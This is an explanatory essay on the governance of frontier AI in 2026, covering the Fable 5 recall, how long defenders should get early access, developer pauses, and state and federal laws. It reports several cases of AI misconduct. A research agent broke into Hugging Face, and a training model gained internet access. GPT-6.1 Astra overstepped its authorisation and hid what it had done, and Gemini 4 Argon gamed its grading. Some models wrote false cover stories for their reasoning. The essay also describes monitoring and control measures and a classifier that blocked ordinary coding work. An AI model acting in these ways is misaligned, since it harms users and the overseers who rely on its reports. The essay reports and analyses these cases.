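President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) emphasises defending government systems and critical infrastructure. Developers may also let the government examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release, under a scheme that Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes as voluntary. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require a licence or advance approval for a model. Trump had rejected a broader draft on 21 May, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive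 order*.

Ten days after the order, on 12 June, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, three days after their launch.

The directive gave no details of the security concern. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called this a narrow trick that revealed only minor flaws, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a law with a transparent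 and fair procedure.

Anthropic later tested the report's examples on other models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the trick more than 99% of the time but also interrupted more ordinary programming work. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to provide staff to help with the testing. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce.

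If Anthropic's tests are right, the government recalled Fable 5 over something attackers could already do with other models. But officials had shown they could stop a commercial release without a licensing law, which changed the risks of launching quickly for every American developer. The recall was possible only because Anthropic had not published the weights.

### How long should defenders have?

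Computer-security researchers have long given defenders a head start. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker and typically waits 90 days before publishing it. This delay works less well when attackers can use AI to find the same flaw themselves. Landolt and colleagues therefore ask how long the developer of such an AI should let only defenders use it.

They model the decision as a game in which the developer moves first and chooses how many weeks defenders will have the new model while attackers have the previous one. After that, everyone has the new model. The developer can also release it to both sides at once or withhold it from both.

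Each week, each side can attempt one step on one flaw. An attacker must find the flaw and build an exploit before doing damage. A defender must find it, write a patch, test the patch and ship it, and users then take about nine more weeks to install it. The attacker can also study a shipped patch to work out what it repairs. These are the model's weekly chances of success at the main steps:

| Step | With Opus 4.6 | With Mythos Preview |
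|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | 22% | 31% |
| Build an exploit | 14% | 26% |
| Write a patch | 24% | 31% |
| Test a patch | 29% | 37% |

A step with a 31% chance of success each week takes a little over three weeks on average (1/0.31). If both sides have Mythos Preview, an attacker working on one flaw needs about seven weeks to build an exploit (1/0.31 + 1/0.26), while the defender needs about ten to ship a patch. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly 12 weeks on average, which gives the defender a slight edge. Giving everyone a better model does not help defenders much, because attackers speed up too. Defenders are more likely to finish writing or testing a patch in a given week than attackers are to finish building an exploit, but defenders have more steps to complete.

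The full calculation uses two flaws and lets both sides choose what to work on. The developer wants to limit the damage to defenders, but pays a cost for every week it waits:

developer's payoff = defenders' welfare − 0.05 × weeks of delay

Landolt and colleagues solve the game for every possible delay and find that the best is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate release, this delay raises defenders' welfare by 3.48 units, where one unit equals a week's damage from a single exploited, unpatched flaw. The developer loses 1.2 units, or 0.05 for each week of delay. The frequency of attacks falls by about a fifth, from 0.34 to 0.27.

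Anthropic released Fable 5 after nine weeks. That is far short of the model's result of 24 weeks, but the result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. With one flaw instead of two, the typical best delay is 12 weeks, and most results lie between nine and 15. Anthropic's choice is just inside that range.

Fable 5 also differs from the public release that Landolt and colleagues model, in which attackers get everything the defenders have. Its classifiers were meant to keep its hacking skills from attackers. If these safeguards work, the defenders' head start did not end on 9 June. In October, 182 days after the April announcement, security professionals still had to apply for less restricted access. Many partners had also been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before Anthropic announced it. If the safeguards fail, attackers got the hacking skills 15 weeks earlier than Landolt and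 colleagues would advise.

### What the 24 weeks depend on

Nobody has measured how often attackers and defenders succeed at each step in a week, so Landolt and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 to play five experts, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, who read test results and estimated the percentages. The researchers then reran the one-flaw game 150 times with rates drawn from the range of these estimates, and some head start was best in 95% of the runs for Mythos. The result therefore mostly holds despite disagreement among the five, but all five were the same AI reading the same evidence, so they may share its mistakes.

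The cost of delay has no public source either. Landolt and colleagues tried many values and chose 0.05, from the middle of the range in which the best delay is neither zero nor the maximum. That choice largely builds in the conclusion that a developer should wait for a while but not forever. It sets the developer's loss from a week's delay at a twentieth of defenders' weekly loss from one unpatched, exploited flaw. A company that expected to lose customers quickly would choose a higher value and release sooner. The researchers accept that the 24 weeks depend on this choice and present the result as a strategy, not a precise duration.

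The model also treats all defenders as a single defender that has the new AI from the first day. In April 2026, about 50 organisations had Mythos Preview, and everyone else was waiting for their patches. Defenders also had thousands of flaws to deal with, rather than the two in the model. Most importantly, the attackers in the model cannot get an equally good AI from another developer before the head start ends.

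### When a substitute arrives

Commey starts from that last possibility. Withholding a model delays only people who can't get something as good elsewhere. A government agency or rich criminal group might steal the weights, copy the model's abilities by training on its answers, or use a competitor's product. A small hospital or a volunteer open-source maintainer usually can't. If well-funded attackers find a substitute faster than ordinary defenders do, restriction gives them an advantage.

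A head start helps a defender only if the defender puts protection in place before the attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the probability as

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where τ is the length of the head start in years, μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place and λ is the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute. In Commey's illustrative example, defenders take about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and attackers just over a year (λ = 0.95). A 63-day head start would then succeed 33% of the time and a 168-day one 58%. If attackers needed only six months on average, the figures would be 30% and 49%. So over a period as short as nine weeks, slow patching is a bigger obstacle than substitutes, which fits what Anthropic reported in May. Substitutes matter more the longer a developer waits.

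Open-weight models were also catching up faster. Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the shorter gap held for a model as strong as Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November 2026. A 24-week head start from 7 April would end on 22 September, so attackers might have a substitute before then.

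A hosted-only period can be short. Moonshot offered its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 through its own servers on 16 July and published the weights 11 days later, on 27 July. Commey counts K3, like DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, among the Chinese releases that add to the world's supply of substitutes. This is a weaker claim than saying that K3 matches Mythos at hacking. The release also helps well-funded users such as state agencies much more than small hospitals, which cannot afford the 64 or more specialised chips that Moonshot recommends for running the model.

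An incident that month showed how restrictions can hinder defenders. Hugging Face discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, and its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own computers. Hugging Face recommended keeping a trusted model in-house for emergencies, but did not conclude that hosted models should drop their safeguards.

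None of this makes immediate release the better policy. Restriction can still stop amateurs who have no other source, and a free public model may help them more than anyone else. Commey compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards is best in 43.6% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31.3%, indefinite restriction in 18.3% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages are shares of the combinations tested, not probabilities. When Commey allows a wider range of assumptions, indefinite restriction does almost as well as publishing with safeguards. Whether to withhold a particular model depends on facts that Commey lists as unmeasured, such as how soon attackers would find a substitute and how quickly defenders would use the extra time.

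### Was Mythos a publicity campaign?

Critics had said that OpenAI advertised GPT-2 by calling it too powerful to release, and there is a reasonable case that Anthropic did the same with Mythos. Anthropic gave free credits to some of the world's largest software buyers and planned to charge participants when the credits ran out. It also judged its safeguards adequate a week after saying that no one had adequate safeguards. Anthropic may also have been short of computing power, in which case a small, prestigious group of early customers would have suited it. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much to use as Fable 5, and in June Anthropic limited subscribers' access to Fable 5 because it was unsure it could meet demand.

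But evidence from outside Anthropic supports the claims about the model's abilities. OpenBSD's maintainers fixed a flaw that people had missed for 27 years, Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in Firefox, and a government institute watched the model complete a simulated break-in. OpenAI had little comparable evidence when it withheld GPT-2. The later finding that weaker models could reproduce the Amazon examples does not undermine these results, because those examples involved simple flaws and came from Fable 5 with its safeguards on.

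The publicity theory also does not easily explain what Anthropic did after it had the attention. The company blocked so many harmless requests that customers complained, and it required business customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. Both measures made Fable 5 harder to sell. Anthropic may well have welcomed the headlines and saved scarce computing power, but neither motive explains why it kept the hacking abilities restricted once it was selling the model to everyone.

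## Cancelled and delayed models, late 2026

In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies acted outside the limits their developers had set, both in tests and in internal use. Hugging Face found an intruder in its systems in July, which turned out to be mainly a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. By the end of November, OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training twice and cancelled a model it had planned to launch in October, and Anthropic had postponed training its next model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all kept launching other products.

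### Two pauses at OpenAI

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever earned a good score) on its newest model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking, the highest in the company's Preparedness Framework.

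OpenAI was also rewriting that framework, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. This overhead may be a larger sacrifice than a two-week pause, because monitoring continues to use chips that could otherwise train models or serve customers.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, the highest danger rating in the framework. It was the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it that month as GPT-6 Astra, after adding stronger safeguards and judging them good enough.

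OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model in training gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers. 日本時事新聞's news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) says that OpenAI's monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job.

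Customers would hardly have noticed this pause, because OpenAI stopped work on its strongest unfinished models but went on selling finished ones. On 29 September, Gangwar (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. Still, OpenAI stopped twice within about two months in 2026 although no law or agreement required it to, whereas no leading developer announced a pause in 2023 when more than 1,000 people asked for one.

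### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and could have announced it at its developer conference on 29 September. On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan, and OpenAI confirmed it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

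*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised. It used outside tools and services and went beyond its assignment without permission. The other tested whether it gave a true account of its actions, and Gangwar reports that it tried to hide what it had or had not done. The two faults are worse together than alone, because an agent that hides its oversteps may keep the user from discovering and correcting them.

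Press reports disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra or postponed it. The Otago Daily Times ran the headline *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026), while Beaumont (2026) wrote in the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company was "delaying" it. "Scrapped" is more accurate for the model itself, since OpenAI confirmed that it would not release it and turned to improving the safety of later models. For customers waiting for a better Astra, the result was a delay, and by 18 November they had GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked above Google's newest model that day.

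The replacement took about seven weeks at most. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, had warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause. OpenAI would need evidence that the improvement carried over to situations it had not tested.

OpenAI cancelled a launch planned for the following month because of test results. In 2024, it had sent out invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before the safety tests began. By cancelling, OpenAI kept a promise it had made after releasing an update that made its model flatter users in April 2025, which was to treat faults such as deception as reasons to block a launch.

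The decision hurt OpenAI's business less than it might have, because the company had released another strong model, GPT-6 Astra, that same month. An agent that lies about what it did with a customer's files is also a poor product. Beaumont reports that the unreleased model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against its unauthorised behaviour. Customers pay for agents largely because of this persistence, so OpenAI could not simply train it away.

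In 2019, many machine-learning researchers attacked OpenAI for withholding GPT-2, complaining that it had no good reason to do so. This time, the scientists quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* thought the company had too much freedom to release its model. Barez called the decision "great news" but did not want such choices to depend on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield asked for enforceable rules led by governments. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it "peculiar that we even debate this", because nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison with 2019 is limited because these were a few invited experts, and because GPT-2 was a research model that other scientists wanted to study, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra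 was a commercial agent that could act on people's accounts.

### A review at each stage

On the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines for "safety cases", which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, about the risks of a system. Other industries where failures can be deadly already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

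A safety case requires the developer to explain why going ahead is safe, whereas an ordinary test programme lets work go ahead if the tests find no danger. In 2025 Miles Brundage had complained that OpenAI was putting the burden of proof on anyone with a concern, and a strict safety case would put it back on the company. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

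The rules it published on 18 November, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, divide a model's life into three stages.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in a sealed-off environment | Containment and monitoring |
| Staff use | Employees, for their real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Release | The public and other organisations | Alignment, classifiers and investigation of misuse afterwards |

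Alignment here means training a model to behave as its developers intend. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop the training or decide not to release the model.

OpenAI said it could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it now trains frontier models without an internet connection and has its strongest models look for ways out. Research models have not finished their safety training, and researchers sometimes run them at a much larger scale than customers do. OpenAI once put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A new system called Control Room cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It would have shortened the September incident, which lasted two and a half hours, only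 if someone had given the order promptly, because most of that time passed after a person had started checking.

Once employees start using a model in their work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI considers this a large change in risk. Before allowing it, the company tests whether the model tries to bypass security restrictions, and replays records of past programming work to see how the model behaves. Before a public release, it runs more tests and publishes a system card, and for its most capable models it brings in outside testers. It also limits some hacking and life-science abilities to users it has vetted, as Anthropic had done with Mythos.

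A company could keep many of the earlier promises while its own employees worked with a much riskier model. The review before staff use fills that gap, but OpenAI still judges its own evidence. Its internal Safety Advisory Group may check decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, according to 日本時事新聞.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot looked much more restrictive.

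### Three delays at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was the Hugging Face break-in. He thought that within six to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents might take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

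Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense at the time, because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so he thought researchers could now make use of extra time. He did not want training to stop. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that developers in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek a deal with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, which it could do alone.

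On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced further measures that Anthropic had taken. Three were delays to different models at different stages.

| What Anthropic held back | Reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | To improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| General release of new frontier models | Classifiers that detect misuse were not good enough | Until the classifiers improve |
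| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | While that work went on |

Some news reports confused Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining with its held-back releases and limited internal deployment. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company was delaying a model's public release and limiting employees' use of it, which would give researchers six more weeks. But the six weeks apply to pretraining, the first stage of training, which a model must go through before anyone can release or use it. The passage Johnson quotes later describes the held-back releases and the limited internal deployment separately and gives no six-week period for either. The Associated Press reported the delay correctly in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of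 its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

The postponed launches most resemble the older kind of caution, because Anthropic held back models it could have sold after judging its safeguards too weak. It had been less strict with Fable 5 in June.

No incident prompted the pretraining delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to hold itself to a higher standard and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. The company had dropped its pledge to pause that February, so this short delay was voluntary.

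Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later models. The wait is meant as a first step towards a speed limit on AI that builds better AI.

### Too little, or good for business?

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the pledge Anthropic had dropped in February. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly. They included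 the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The signers could agree that Anthropic's conduct contradicted its warnings even if they disagreed about what it should do instead. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

Amodei's essay came 12 days later and answered only part of the charge. He still considered a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the technology first. He argued that a careful leading company encourages its competitors to adopt better practices. He said he had seen this happen in recruitment, where other companies took an interest in a particular safety practice after new hires told them it was why they had chosen Anthropic.

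In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) liked the recruitment story but disagreed with the conclusion. He argued that Anthropic's race to be the safest company also draws others into a race to build superintelligence, and he considered even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". He also noted that, by Amodei's account, a company can set a good example from second place. This weakens the case for staying in front, although Amodei thinks the example works better from the lead.

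The forecaster Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, concedes that this is probably a slight underestimate. They estimated that the 14-day wait would have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over that research.

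These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and they don't measure what Anthropic said the pretraining delay was for, which was making weights harder to steal. Six weeks spent on that could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon as they would have without the delay. For people who want a long slowdown, however, the estimate supports the complaint that the delay is mostly symbolic. METR had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, and estimated a few weeks earlier that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before.

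Others suspected that the delay suited Anthropic. One commenter on the forum LessWrong asked whether it was "safety-washing", in response to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Perhaps Anthropic had just finished pretraining some new models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter noticed that the delay would end around when the new Congress took its seats. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors do not seem to have expected a serious loss, though a newly listed share can jump for many reasons.

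Defenders on the same page replied that Anthropic was also moving researchers from improving its models to safety work, and that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access", so they could compare the computing schedule with what Amodei wrote. Until they do, the postponed launches are better evidence of caution than the pause, because Anthropic could have sold the products it held back.

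### Google's autumn

Google released models faster than ever. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis's *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). As a coding agent, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at roughly half the cost per task. A company that holds back a model in such a market gives customers an immediate reason to consider a competitor's.

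One of the four, Gemini 4 Carbon, was available only to selected users at first. It was still restricted when it took first place in the firm's overall ranking on 28 October, nine points ahead of its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. The restricted start looks similar to Anthropic's treatment of Mythos, but by itself it is weak evidence of caution.

Google had also found some misconduct in its own models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), published in October, reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, but that in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. No outside standard defined how much deception or rule-breaking was too much, so each company set its own limit.

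OpenAI also kept up its pace. It launched GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna in September and announced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, on 5 November. GPT-6.2 Astra was available within two weeks of that announcement. The companies were holding back particular models but still expected a steady flow of new ones.

### The models the public never sees

By late November, many arguments about caution concerned what companies did before releasing a model, whereas earlier ones had mostly concerned the release itself. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. Some employees wanted to keep future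 frontier models for internal use only, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

Her sources gave technical reasons. Reinforcement learning can teach a capable model to cheat when cheating earns a high score. Developers used to catch this by reading the reasoning that models wrote out, but the most advanced models sometimes hid it or wrote a false "cover story". The sources were anonymous, and "many employees" could mean a small share of either company. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases, which is consistent with the sources' account.

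A model never intended for release carried out the Hugging Face break-in from OpenAI's own research systems, so keeping a model inside the company would not have prevented it. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A restricted release protects the public from people who would misuse a model, but not from the model's own behaviour while it is working for its developer, often with access to source code and internal systems that no customer would get.

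Some researchers had expected companies to keep their best models to themselves, though largely for other reasons. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release models capable of AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on things such as the company or the government.

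The most common reason for expecting secrecy was competitive advantage, which came up in 12 interviews. A company that sold an automated researcher would speed up its rivals. Scarce computing power came up in ten. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case renting it to customers would be a waste. Concern about the spread of dangerous or valuable abilities came up in only six.

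On the other side, the need for revenue and investment came up in ten interviews. A startup founder thought people overrated the chance of secrecy, because "Holding a model back is expensive" and companies need to raise billions every year. Government intervention came up in seven interviews, and one researcher imagined the FBI raiding a company that tried to keep such a model for itself. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the percentages are weak evidence about researchers in general.

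The interviews took place before the incidents of 2026, but they help in interpreting what followed. If companies withhold their strongest models in 2027, they may be acting on the fears that Mills reported, or they may have found that the models are more profitable when used for internal research. Either way, outsiders would know less, since developers usually publish a system card only when they launch a model. Participants worried that progress would speed up out of public view and that power would concentrate in a few companies. That is why outside evaluators, who can examine a model that has no launch date, became so important in the autumn.

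### New state laws and federal bills

Two more state laws take effect at the start of 2027, joining California's SB 53. New York's RAISE Act requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days for reporting. A first violation in New York can cost up to $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

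Illinois's SB 315 resembles the New York law but will also require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), called it the first state law to require such audits. Neither state will require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

Of three major proposals in Congress, only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government block dangerous models without requiring approval for every advanced one. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by 4 December.

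Amodei also wants the government to be able to block, under a defined procedure, commercial releases as well as training and internal deployment that pose an unacceptable risk. He wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling" for the states. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the autumn's worries about unreleased models. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, more than ten times the length of Anthropic's delay.

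## Measuring how much caution persisted

The cancelled and delayed models of late 2026 drew attention partly because they were unusual. Judging how common caution is requires comparing launch dates, disclosures and written promises across many companies over several years, and each of these is only a partial measure.

### Seven releases compared

| Model | From finished model to release | Testing before release | Outside testers | System card or similar report |
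|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Unknown; full weights came 264 days after the announcement | About nine months, while smaller versions were public | Four research partners | Before the full release |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | Unknown; early versions existed by August 2022 | About six months, including safety work | Yes, from August 2022 | Same day |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI, May 2024) | Unknown | One week for the main danger tests; outside red-teaming from early March | More than 100 | 87 days later |
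| o3 (OpenAI, April 2025) | Unknown | Days, according to press reports | Yes | Same day |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google, March 2025) | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, as Google said in August | 22 days later |
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 42 days later |
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic, April 2026) | No general release; a public model of similar ability followed after 63 days | Partners used it for several weeks before the announcement | UK AI Security Institute and partner organisations | Hacking results on the day of the announcement |

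The table has no completion dates, so it can't show whether developers now release models sooner after finishing them. Completion is also hard to define, since OpenAI tested the launch version of GPT-4 only four days before releasing it.

The testing times are hard to compare. GPT-4's six months included time spent fixing problems, GPT-4o's week covered only the tests under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and the figure for o3 comes from anonymous sources. Google and xAI reported later than OpenAI did, but they may have tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 for days or for months, so it would be wrong to conclude that they tested less.

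The dates of the safety reports are complete, and they don't show reports coming steadily later. Late reporting had already occurred in 2024, when OpenAI took longer to publish GPT-4o's report than Google or xAI took in 2025. OpenAI then published o3's report on launch day. But several of these models are well known because something went wrong, so they are not a fair sample of all releases.

### From months between models to weeks

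*Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) analyses a Stanford catalogue of 418 models released between January 2018 and February 2025. Annual releases tripled in 2022 and passed 180 in 2023, or about one every two days. But 95 organisations published their first model in 2023, so newcomers produced roughly half of that year's models or more. The total therefore shows that more organisations were releasing models, but it doesn't show that any one company sped up.

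Launch dates give a rough measure of how much caution persisted at individual companies. Each average below is the time between a company's first and last launch, divided by the number of gaps between launches. Only main models are included, so the true average gap was shorter for companies that also launched others.

| Company and period | Models counted | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019 to March 2023 | GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 (in ChatGPT), GPT-4 | About 16 months |
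| OpenAI, January to August 2025 | o3-mini, GPT-4.1, o3, gpt-oss, GPT-5 | At most 7 weeks |
| OpenAI, September to November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Sol, Luna and Cyber, GPT-6.2 Astra | At most 20 days |
| Google DeepMind, autumn 2026 | Four Gemini 4 models | About 16 days |

Part of the change comes from how releases are counted, because companies now sell several variants of a model where they once sold one. Counting only OpenAI's whole-number generations is a stricter test. GPT-4 came 33 months after GPT-3, GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, and GPT-6 came 13 months after GPT-5. The gap still more than halved, although OpenAI decides which model gets a new number.

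The European Union's code of practice suggests giving outside testers four weeks with a model. A developer that launches a model every 16 days can do this only by having them test more than one model at a time.

Releasing models in quick succession does not prove that testing got worse. A small change may need fewer checks, and an automated test that runs overnight may find what once took a team weeks. However, the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users was also a small change, and OpenAI's automated tests missed the problem. To show whether faster releases came from better tools or less thorough testing, developers would have to publish how much each model differs from the last and how many staff hours went into testing it.

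### What developers disclose

Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez also found that documentation got worse as developers released more models. It was most complete in 2020, when a few unusually well-documented models made up much of the total. By 2024, developers left out even the number of parameters for about two-fifths of new models. The share of new models with open licences and downloadable weights was about three-quarters in 2019, fell sharply in 2020 and 2021, and did not rise above half afterwards.

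Comparing a few yearly totals cannot show that speed caused the decline. The newcomers may have documented less, or companies may have had more trade secrets to protect. A model's size is also a weak indicator of its safety. OpenAI disclosed almost no technical details of o3 but published its safety results at launch.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* addresses risk more directly. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what the company discloses, from training data to the effects of its products. Two people score every answer independently, and companies can dispute the result.

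| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Researchers searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies submitted reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies submitted reports; researchers compiled six |

The scores before and after the 17-point fall are not directly comparable, because the researchers kept only nine questions unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and made some of the rest stricter. The share of contacted companies that submitted reports also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page. In 2024, companies had made new information public on about 17 questions on average, which explains much of that year's improvement.

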